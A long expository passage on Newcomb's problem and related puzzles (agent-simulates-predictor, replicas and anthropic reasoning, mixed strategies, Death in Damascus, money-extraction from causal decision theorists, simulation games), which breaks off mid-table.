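Even a player who isn't a contrarian might want to find out the forecast, if only to know what she is choosing between. A problem known as "agent simulates predictor" suggests that being able to find it out can cost her nearly a million dollars.

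The philosopher Gary Drescher described the problem, and people who study decision-making by computer programs have since worked on it. Suppose the player is a program with far more computing power than the predictor. The second box is opaque again, but the player can find out the forecast by running the predictor's entire calculation. She then knows what the box contains, and she takes both boxes because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the contents are.

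The predictor isn't powerful enough to follow all her calculations, but it only needs to see that she will compute the forecast and take both boxes whatever the answer is. It therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. She computes this forecast correctly, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A weaker player who couldn't compute the forecast, and who took one box because she expected the forecast to match her choice, would have got $1,000,000.

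This predictor would lose the race that Lewis and Richardson describe, because the player can compute more steps. It succeeds because it can work out where her calculation leads without carrying it out. That shortcut wouldn't work against a contrarian, whose choice does depend on the result of the calculation.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two mathematical versions of the problem, and the player does well in one of them. In both, the player is a program that searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor searches for a proof of what the player will do.

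One of the two programs uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and can search for proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. But this second program can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

In the version that turns out well, the player has the stronger axioms. It can't run through the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove that the predictor's conclusions are trustworthy. It can therefore prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have proved this in advance and filled the box, and the player will get $1,000,000. If its axioms are consistent, it can't prove that any action leads to $1,001,000. So it takes one box, the predictor proves that it will, and the box is full.

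In the other version, the predictor has the stronger axioms and the player has the unlimited search. The player can run through the predictor's whole calculation and learn the forecast. If the forecast is one-boxing, the player can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it is two-boxing, the player can prove that taking both leads to $1,000, and can't prove that taking one leads to anything better. The player takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

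The player in the second version has in effect made the opaque box transparent. To do well, it would have to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing that the box was full, and the predictor would have to foresee that it would do so. Otherwise, it would be better off unable to look.

A reader of the post says one could argue that this player is right to take both boxes, because its axioms can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The reader still finds the result worrying, because the player proves that one-boxing would lead to $0 and finds no proof that it would lead to $1,000,000, although a player that one-boxed for good reasons would have found the money.

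## When the predictor runs a copy of the player

A predictor could make a replica of the player, put it in front of two replica boxes, and see what the replica takes, without having to reason about her. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) calls simulation the predictive process "par excellence".

Most ruses depend on the predictor seeing only part of the player. Suppose a player has rehearsed for weeks to answer questions as a one-boxer would, think fondly of the opaque box during the scan, and then take both boxes. This might fool an interviewer, and perhaps a machine that reads only her present thoughts. But a replica made from the scan also remembers the rehearsal. When it reaches its copy of the second room, it takes both boxes as planned, so the predictor leaves the real opaque box empty. If the player has brought a sealed envelope to change her mind at the last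 moment, the replica opens a copy of it.

A player deceives this predictor only if the replica takes one box and the original takes both. Whatever makes the original take both must therefore be missing from the replica and its surroundings.

That is easier if the replica is a poor one. For Lewis, who had replied to Scriven in a 1966 paper with Richardson, a replica can be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis notes that even a very unreliable replica can create a Newcomb problem, because the 50.05% threshold applies to replicas too. But another person can't carry out a plan that only the player has thought of.

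### What a close simulation involves

Neal argues that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require a much closer replica. A player's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes back to her, or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and sorting people into groups won't reveal that. He describes the prediction roughly as follows:

1. While the player is in the examination room, the predictor measures her brain and body in great detail.
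2. It also gathers detailed information about the rooms, which it has to isolate from the outside world.
3. A powerful computer simulates her deliberation in the second room, faster than real time.
4. The predictor fills the real boxes according to what the simulated player takes, before the real player enters the second room.

Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* gives an example of why a predictor might need so much detail. A player standing in front of the boxes starts thinking about an annoying counsellor at his childhood summer camp. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to reproduce much of what was in his head.

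Readers of the post objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied, correctly, that a player could make the choice depend on anything, but few players would do so.

One reader, Wolfgang, also pointed out that the predictor's task would become much easier if Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous. The predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted the argument, and forecast one-boxing if so. But then it wouldn't be running a replica, and a player who knew this would do better to take both boxes.

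### Original or replica?

Aaronson argues that if the replica is conscious, it has the same experiences as the original player. Both remember arriving at the facility, see two boxes and wonder what to do, so a player can't tell which of them she is. In his example, a player pinches herself to try to prove that she is real, but the replica does the same.

If she is the replica, her choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the predictor puts in the real box. Neal (2006) makes the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He thinks it also answers Nozick's story about a friend who can see into the opaque box and would always advise taking both boxes. If the player is the replica, the friend may not be there, and a friend who was there and understood the situation would advise taking only the opaque one.

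This table shows how much the original takes home in each case:

| | Player is the original, replica takes one box | Player is the original, replica takes both | Player is the replica, original takes one box | Player is the replica, original takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
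| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither choice is better in every column, so two-boxing is no longer dominant. Neal assumes that the player thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the replica, and that she wants the original to have the money in either case. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth more than two-boxing by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

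Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the same figure in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* EDT also recommends one box. By Neal's calculation, the difference is $999,000 × R, or nearly $999,000 when the predictor is almost always right. This is about twice the CDT figure because EDT also treats the player's choice of one box as evidence that her counterpart will do the same.

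Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed detailed replicas without considering that the player might be one. Lewis would take the $1,000 however reliable the replica was, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. This reasoning holds only if he knows he is the original. If he might be the replica, he could accept Neal's conclusion and remain a causal decision theorist.

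Neal admits that the player's uncertainty may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, which require players to know their situation, including that the boxes have already been filled. He thinks anyone who insists on that rule should conclude that no genuine Newcomb problem has a nearly perfect predictor.

A different argument for one-boxing would apply even to a player who knew she was the original. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had not accepted the full force of his own points. If a person with a true double throws a stone, the double must throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", which he says isn't true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. FDT treats copies in a related way. A strict causal decision theorist would reply that the replica has already chosen, so nothing the original does will affect its choice.

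### How sure the player has to be

The odds don't have to be even. Let w be the probability that the player is the original. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

(1 − w) × $1,000,000 − w × $1,000,

which is negative only if w is greater than 1,000/1,001. The player should therefore take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% sure that she is the original. With Mackie's smaller prize of $10,000, she would have to be more than 10/11 sure, or about 91%.

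A player might try to arrange a signal that only the original will receive. She could ask a friend to ring a bell outside the building while she deliberates, and resolve to take both boxes if she hears it and one box if she doesn't. If the simulation leaves out the bell, the copy takes one box, and the original hears the bell, takes both boxes, and receives $1,001,000.

But the predictor may learn about the bell when it scans her brain, and add it to the simulation. Call the probability of this b. The plan has an expected payoff of

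(1 − b) × $1,001,000 + b × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − b × $1,000,000,

which is more than the $1,000,000 she would get by simply taking one box only if b is less than 0.1%. Someone who has just heard the bell reaches the same threshold by asking which one she is. The original always hears it and the replica hears it with probability b, so the probability of being the original is 1 / (1 + b), which exceeds 1,000/1,001 only when b is below 0.1%. It is also the threshold for any other ruse against a predictor that is otherwise always right, since s must then be greater than 0.999.

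The player may not even know whether there is a replica. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin. It simulates the player if the coin lands tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box if the coin lands heads. There are two common ways to calculate the probability that the player is the replica. If she learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, the probability is 1/4. If she is equally likely to be any of the people who might be choosing, it is 1/3, because tails produces two choosers and heads only one.

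Both methods have awkward consequences, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* shows with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a coin while someone is under anaesthetic. On heads, a thousand copies of the person wake up in identical white rooms. On tails, only the original person wakes up, in a white room. Many people think that anyone who wakes up should give heads a probability of one half. But suppose that, on heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. By the same reasoning, someone who wakes up in a white room should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, which many people find just as hard to accept.

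The disagreement hardly affects what CDT recommends. With Cooper and colleagues' coin, CDT favours one-boxing by $249,250 if the probability of being the replica is 1/4, and by about $332,700 if it is 1/3. CDT recommends one box unless the chance that the predictor simulates this player is below about one in 500 by the first method, or one in 1,000 by the second. Neal leaves aside players who merely suspect a simulation, but by this calculation a fairly slight suspicion would be enough to favour one-boxing. With current technology, though, players have no serious reason to suspect a simulation, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes from any predictor that exists today.

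### Would the replica be conscious, and would it care?

Neal's argument relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is right, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious.

Some philosophers think that a simulation could behave exactly like a person without having any experiences, and they call such a being a zombie. A player who was sure that the simulation was a zombie could conclude from her own experiences that she was the original. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into groups, and so take both boxes. But knowing that she was the original wouldn't help her deceive the predictor. The zombie would go through the same steps, declare that it was conscious and take both boxes, so the original would find the opaque box empty.

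Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument may not require a conscious replica, or even a literal simulation. Perhaps a player should think she might be anything that is sure to act exactly as she does, including a prediction in somebody else's mind. They prove that if the prediction changes smoothly with the player's probability of choosing each act, some set of beliefs about who she might be makes CDT allow whichever plan would have been best to adopt in advance. In Newcomb's problem, that plan is one-boxing. But there are infinitely many such sets of beliefs, and the proof gives her no independent reason to hold any of them. Wondering whether she is part of a calculation that has no thoughts is also different from wondering whether she is a simulated person.

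The argument also requires the replica to care about the original. Neal considers a replica that expects the predictor to switch it off soon after it chooses, and doesn't care what happens to the original's money. A player who would feel this way if she were a replica should choose as if she were the original, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the replica's thoughts are almost identical to the original's, and it never knows for certain that it isn't the original. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent, since people also change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. Neal's 2006 paper mentions another possible motive. If the player meant to give the money to charity all along, the replica would want the charity to have it.

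The player needs to care only a little about the original's winnings. If she is equally likely to be the original or the replica, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as she would, as the replica, value each dollar the original wins at more than a tenth of a cent of her own money.

### Could anyone make a good enough copy?

In classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule in the player's body to any precision without disturbing her, then calculate what she would do. Quantum physics rules this out. Under the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state while leaving the original unchanged.

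But a replica may not have to be perfect. If thinking depends only on larger features of the brain, such as the strengths of the connections between its cells, the predictor might be able to measure those well enough. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* argues that the brain almost certainly stores and processes information classically, because complicated quantum states would not last long in such a warm, wet place. Even so, the effects of tiny quantum events could grow until they changed a decision. Aaronson leaves open whether anyone could copy a mind. He hopes not, because copies create so many puzzles about identity, but he admits that this is no evidence about the physics.

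Neal guesses that someone could in principle create a conscious being very like the player, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently from the player.

These differences don't automatically help a deceiver. If the replica chooses differently from the original 5% of the time, whichever choice the original makes, the player faces a predictor that is 95% accurate. To benefit from the differences, a deceiver would need the replica to make a particular mistake almost every time.

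Neal's 2006 paper distinguishes errors a player could exploit from those she couldn't. If the simulation is excellent but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly, no player has reason to think that she in particular can beat the game. But the simulation might instead go wrong whenever a player thinks of one particular argument. If that argument led her to take both boxes and the replica never thought of it, she would win $1,001,000. If she knew about this fault, she could also infer from having thought of the argument that she was the original.

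None of these physical difficulties would protect a player that was a computer program. Neal observes that standard digital computers are designed so that their contents can be copied exactly. If the program deliberated in an artificial environment, with no camera or other connection to the outside world, a predictor could run a copy in the same environment on a faster computer and know the program's choice in advance. No ruse could then work, because both runs would end in the same choice.

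Neal doesn't assume that such a program should choose as a human should. It isn't clear whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or only one, and if only one, there may be no question of which one the player is. If two runs would produce two beings, Neal asks, would a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also produce two?

### Several imperfect replicas

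A predictor that can't make one accurate replica might run several rough ones and go with the majority. Neal analyzes the case of three replicas, where the player and all the replicas choose at random, each taking one box with probability p. He assumes the predictor can't foresee any individual random choice.

At least two of the three replicas take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

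so the original's expected payoff is

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The expected payoff is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983, so the best plan is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The original then occasionally collects the extra $1,000. If only one replica takes both boxes, the other two outvote it and the opaque box is still full. The expected payoff under this plan is $1,000,000.08.

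A player who doesn't know which of the four she is reaches the same answer. She has a 1/4 chance of being the original, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a replica, in which case her choice matters only if the other two replicas disagree, and the probability of that is 2p(1 − p). Under both CDT and EDT, the advantage of taking one box is

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

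This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, so at that point she has no reason to regret either result of her random choice.

The plan gains only eight cents, but it does outwit the predictor, which usually forecasts one-boxing on the rare occasions when the original takes both boxes. The gain is larger when the prizes are closer in value. If the large prize is only $10,000, the best plan is to take both boxes about 1.7% of the time, which is worth about $8.40 more than always taking one.

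Cooper and colleagues give an example where random choice matters more. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first decision when she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, Theodora acts as if she had run three replicas of Dorothea, doing what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea scores 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Dorothea defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects.

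Dorothea's expected score is about 2.08 whether she always cooperates or always defects. Her best plan is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which raises her expected score to about 2.19. The majority vote conceals many of her defections, as it does for Neal's player, but only because her random choices can differ from the replicas'.

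## Choosing at random so that there is nothing to read

Dorothea can hide some of her defections because a random choice need not come out the same way twice. A player can use this against any predictor, even one that knows her whole plan. If she plans to toss a coin in the second room and act on the result, the examination may reveal that she will toss it and which side means two boxes, but not how it will land. Game theorists call a plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

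In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random, as protection against being found out. In one of their examples, matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then show their coins. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the other player wins if they differ. A player who settles on heads will lose to a matcher who discovers this. If she chooses at random instead, there is no plan for the matcher to discover, because she doesn't know what she will show either.

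Suppose she shows heads with probability p and the matcher shows heads with probability q. The coins agree with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

If the other player shows heads with probability 1/2, the matcher has a 1/2 chance of winning whichever side they show, so they gain nothing by learning that probability. If the probability is 0.6, a matcher who learns it can show heads every time and win 60% of the rounds.

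Choosing at random protects a player from being predicted, but it also prevents her from exploiting a predictable opponent. If she tosses a fair coin, she wins half her rounds on average however skilled her opponent is, even if he always shows heads and she could have beaten him every time.

### Three ways to forecast a coin toss

Any wrong guess helps the player in matching pennies, but in Newcomb's problem the only mistake that helps her is a forecast that she will take one box. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem also doesn't specify what the predictor should forecast for someone who chooses at random. Let p now be the probability that she takes one box, and suppose the predictor knows p exactly but can't foresee which choice she will make.

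The predictor might simply forecast the likelier act. *Cheating Omega*, an online post named after its predictor, shows how to exploit this with two coins. The player takes both boxes if both coins land tails, and otherwise takes one. Since one-boxing has a probability of 3/4, the predictor fills the opaque box. As long as p is above 1/2, the player's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

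which is $1,000,250 with two coins and approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards 1/2. The trick works just as well if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If it reverses 1% of its forecasts at random, a one-boxer expects $990,000 and a player with two coins expects $990,250.

Nozick had already blocked this plan in an endnote to his 1969 paper, which stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to choose at random. She then gets nothing when she takes one box and $1,000 when she takes both, so her expected winnings are only (1 − p) × $1,000, where p is the probability that she takes one box. With the two coins, they fall from $1,000,250 to $250.

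Aaronson proposed a third rule, which Neal mentions in a note. If the player will take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p. Her expected payoff is then

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

Each percentage point the player adds to her probability of two-boxing gains her $10 on average from the transparent box and costs her $10,000 on average from the opaque one, so her best plan is to always take only the opaque box (p = 1).

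| Probability of taking one box | Predictor forecasts the likelier act | Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | Predictor fills the box with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 3/4 | $1,000,250 | $250 | $750,250 |
| Just above 1/2 | about $1,000,500 | about $500 | about $500,500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The three columns differ in how the predictor treats a player whose probabilities it knows. The coins are equally secret in all three, but the player profits from keeping the outcome hidden only under the first rule.

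Neal thinks Nozick's rule is unmotivated. He points out that people commonly choose at random in games, and he compares the rule to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms, which everyone would find odd. That is a good objection to building the rule into a problem about rational choice. But the rule would be very effective for a predictor that wanted to discourage coin-tossing, since the predictor would only have to foresee that the player will toss a coin.

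One reader of *Cheating Omega* objected that nobody can be certain to take one box, if only because they might die first, so a rule that required certainty would never pay out. Another suggested filling the box for anyone whose probability of one-boxing is above 99.95%. A player could still exploit this by taking both boxes with a probability just under 0.05%, but she would gain less than 50 cents on average.

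### Obeying the coin

Even under the most favourable rule, the player has to act on the result of the coin tosses. She knows that the predictor has filled the box, because she was likelier to take one box than both. If the result is to take one, she knows that taking both would pay $1,000 more. But if she would always override that result, her real probability of one-boxing is zero, and a predictor who knows this leaves the box empty. This is the toxin puzzle again, except that the resolution she has to keep is to follow a coin toss. The player in *Cheating Omega* deals with this by committing herself in advance.

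Neal uses a similar case to show that random choice changes what a predictor's accuracy means. Suppose half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee any individual choice, forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. It correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, so R is 0.8.

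But a player who has settled on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing can work out that the box is full, so she knows the forecast will be right only if she takes one box. This breaks Neal's condition about private knowledge, just as knowing that a ruse will work does. Before she learns the result of her random choice, she should still think the forecast has an 80% chance of being right. Neal considers accepting this weaker condition for players who randomise.

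As with other ruses, a predictor's good record limits how many people can have used this one. At 99% accuracy, no more than about 4% of past players can have tossed two coins, since each of them had a 1/4 chance of proving the predictor wrong. If the trick became popular, the record would get worse, and new players couldn't easily tell whether the predictor had lost its skill or many players had been tossing coins.

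Choosing at random works only if the predictor, and not just the player, can't foresee the result. Neal imagines someone who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result seems random to her because she probably doesn't know it until she does the sum, but anybody with her phone number can do the same sum. A computer's "random" numbers have the same weakness if they come from a formula. A predictor that simulated the room in enough detail might even foresee an ordinary coin toss, which is why the player in *Cheating Omega* uses a phone app that gets its coin flips from quantum events.

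### Death in Damascus

Tossing a coin is worth at most $500 in the standard Newcomb problem, but it can be worth much more to someone who loses whenever the forecast is right. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described such a case in 1978, using a version of the story about Death that Slezak compared to Burgess's proposal. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him that they have an appointment the next day. Death's appointment book lists either Damascus or Aleppo, and nobody can change the entry. Death chose the city by predicting where the man would be, and his predictions are almost always right. If the man is in the other city, he will live for many more years.

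Whichever city the man chooses, his decision is evidence that he will die there. The online article *Death in Damascus* explains that if he finds himself deciding to stay in Damascus, he learns that staying will be fatal and that Aleppo would be safe. If he finds himself leaving for Aleppo, he learns that he will die there only because he went.

Suppose survival is worth 10 to him and death 0, and let d be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. On CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 10 × d and staying is worth 10 × (1 − d). If he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, and trusts Death's forecasts, d is about 0.1, so staying is worth about 9 and going about 1. As he becomes more inclined to stay, d rises and Aleppo looks better. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's preference doesn't shift with the player's inclination, because two-boxing is dominant.

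This instability can cost a causal decision theorist money. In another version of the article *Death in Damascus*, the man chooses a city and at the same time decides whether to buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he doesn't revise his beliefs while choosing, at least one city must seem to offer an even chance of survival or better, so the ticket seems worth at least $5.50. He buys it and goes to that city. Once he sees his choice, he thinks the ticket is worthless, and the seller can buy it back for a cent and keep 99 cents.

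He might try to avoid this by noticing his first impulse, revising his beliefs and reconsidering until he reaches a decision that still looks best once he knows he has made it. Philosophers call such a decision ratifiable. Neither choice of city is ratifiable, so he could go on reconsidering forever.

### Paying for an unpredictable coin

In Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Tossing it raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, so nearly everyone's first reaction is that he should pay.

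CDT never recommends paying for the coin. If the fee is worth 0.1 to the man, the coin is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The two cities are worth 10 × d and 10 × (1 − d), which add up to 10, so whatever he believes about where Death is, at least one city is worth 5 or more and looks better than the coin. EDT values each city at almost nothing, because his choosing it is evidence that Death is there, so it recommends paying even a large fee. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong.

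Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. One of Lu's replies is that the man may not need to buy a coin from the merchant, because he can randomize for free in his own head. Suppose he repeatedly revises his inclinations as CDT suggests, leaning a little towards whichever city looks better. He ends up undecided, with a probability of one half for each city. Something other than his reasons must then settle where he goes, and in Harper's phrase he has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device".

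Ahmed must assume that Death can predict how this indecision will end. Lu doubts that any method could. Statistics from the man's past would be a poor guide, since he has never met Death before. A simulation of his reasoning would only reach the point of indecision, because after that the outcome seems random even to him.

This second argument assumes too quickly that Death can't foresee what the man can't. The sum of a phone number's digits seems random to someone who hasn't added them up. If a detail of the man's brain breaks the tie, a simulation that includes that detail will break it the same way.

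Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first kick, the goalkeeper watches her movements as she runs up. She should use the gadget at the last moment, and CDT agrees, because it makes those movements useless as evidence. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when she walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar her without helping her, and that people favour the coin in Ahmed's case because they confuse that case with the first kick.

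This intuition is hard to share if the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots with his eyes closed, because kickers who use the gadget would then score half the time and those who don't would score 1% of the time. Lu admits that causal decision theorists will do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and their own indecision can't protect them, but blames their situation.

In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz points out that the result depends on exactly what Death can foresee. With the same values for life and death, the average payoffs are:

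| What Death can foresee | CDT, if it recommends staying undecided | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin, but not how indecision ends | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four cases count against EDT, and only one counts against CDT. Even in that one, Schwarz doesn't think CDT recommends indecision. A man who knows that he is undecided, and that Death can foresee how his indecision ends, can be sure that he will die. Going straight to either city then looks better, and so does tossing the coin. But if he becomes certain that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance without the fee. So whatever his state of mind, he has a reason to change it. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may offer no advice here, or may need an extra rule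 for choosing among unstable states. Schwarz also notes that the natural ranking of those states puts the coin first.

To make this more palatable, he supposes that the merchant's fee is the man's arms. Only a man who would actually pay it has made himself unpredictable. A man who expected to pay could be tempted to keep his arms and go to Aleppo, reasoning that Death had been unable to predict him. If Death foresees that the man will give in to this temptation, Death will be waiting in Aleppo.

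### Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

These stories make CDT look bad in a situation nobody will face. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death with a seller who has a motive to set up the problem. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

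Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong, so he gets 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, on average for his dollar. He would do better to buy nothing, which is what he should do under EDT. Under CDT, he should value the boxes using the beliefs he held before taking account of his own choice. She left at most one box empty, so his probabilities of finding money in the two boxes add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that he made a bad deal.

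Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. If she can guess with 52% accuracy which box the buyer will take, she can put $2.04 in the other one. He will value at least one box at $1.02 or more, although the box he buys is worth only about 98 cents on average. A defender of CDT might answer that nobody could predict such a buyer, but the buyer has to be completely unpredictable to be safe.

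The buyer can make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin. If he chooses a box by a fair toss, he finds the $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. The seller can respond with Nozick's rule and leave both boxes empty if she predicts that he will use a coin. But a buyer who follows CDT and suspects this may buy nothing and keep his dollar. The seller therefore does better if she watches him and empties the boxes only when she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so under CDT he should not toss it. He goes back to picking a box himself and loses money.

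A buyer who follows CDT also never strictly prefers the coin to the two boxes. At best, he ranks them equal. He could break the tie alphabetically and still follow CDT, but he would then lose every time the seller knew his habit. Some buyers, such as computer programs without access to randomness, have no coin to use.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several other replies. One is that the case is as irrelevant to judging CDT as an underwater test is to judging a car, but they note that it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which CDT is supposed to get right. Another is that people can reasonably judge a plan differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, the player can no longer influence the opaque box after the examination, so CDT can advise committing to one box beforehand and taking both afterward, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

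Another response is to change CDT. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help a buyer without a coin, because buying either box makes the other look better, and buying nothing makes both look full. If he follows on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he avoids the 20-cent payment but not the original bad deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities, including, for each box, one on which that box is probably empty. He judges each purchase by the least favourable set, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that pays $1,000 more on any probabilities. They regard the case as a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its usual form, which seems fair for buyers who can't randomise in secret, but it is less serious for those who can.

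### How badly people randomise

Most people who try to be unpredictable make up a sequence that feels random instead of flipping a coin. Machines have been exploiting the patterns in such sequences since the 1950s. At Bell Labs, the engineer D. W. Hagelbarger built a machine out of telephone relays that played matching pennies against people. His paper *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* explains that a machine that could adjust to its surroundings might be useful to a telephone company, which served large numbers of customers with changing needs.

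His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that the machine makes a secret prediction before a person moves a lever left or right. The machine scores a point if its prediction is right, and the person scores if it is wrong. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's remark that the machine plays more in the manner of Edgar Allan Poe than of von Neumann. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his classmates' marbles at a similar guessing game by judging how clever each opponent is and working out what someone that clever would do next.

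Shannon's machine predicts a player's next move using only their past play. It distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the player won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they switched moves between them. For each situation, it records whether the player then repeated their last move or switched. If they did the same thing the last two times the situation arose, it predicts that they will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random. Someone who tends to switch after two losses, for example, soon starts losing to it.

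A player who tosses a fair coin will win half the rounds, but a player who knows how the machine works can do better by deceiving it. In each of the eight situations, she makes the same move twice and then the opposite one, which is certain to win because the machine predicts a third repetition. The machine then has no pattern to use, so it guesses, and her next move in that situation wins half the time. If that move repeats her last one there, it sets up a new pattern for her to break. She therefore alternates between certain wins and even chances, and wins 75% of the rounds. But she has to remember what she did in all eight situations, and few people could do that for long.

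Later programs have more data. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors using its opponent's past moves and the records of other players. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost, which means it won about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties. Against people who chose at random, it would have won about 50%.

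The people playing it presumably had little at stake, and many may not have tried very hard. They also gave the program many rounds to learn from, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem chooses only once. But if a seller could guess a buyer's choice with even half the program's margin over chance, the seller would still be much more accurate than the trick with the boxes requires.

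## Games in which one player can pay to predict the other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem studies every player and fills the boxes by a fixed rule, however much effort that takes. A predictor that has its own interests and must pay for each forecast has to decide whether the forecast is worth buying. The player can consider this too, and may get away with a betrayal simply because the predictor didn't buy a forecast.

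Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) define a "simulation game" in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. It takes an ordinary game in which two players each choose an act, and also lets one of them pay a fixed cost to learn what the other will do and then make the best reply. The other player can't react to having been examined. The paper's motivating case is AI agents, because anyone who has an agent's source code may be able to run it in advance.

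Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, give an example. Bob asks Alice for a loan of $100,000, which he can use to make a profit of $40,000. She can trust him or walk out. If she trusts him, he can cooperate and share the profit, or defect and keep her money. She can also pay $2,000 to predict him first. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

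| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
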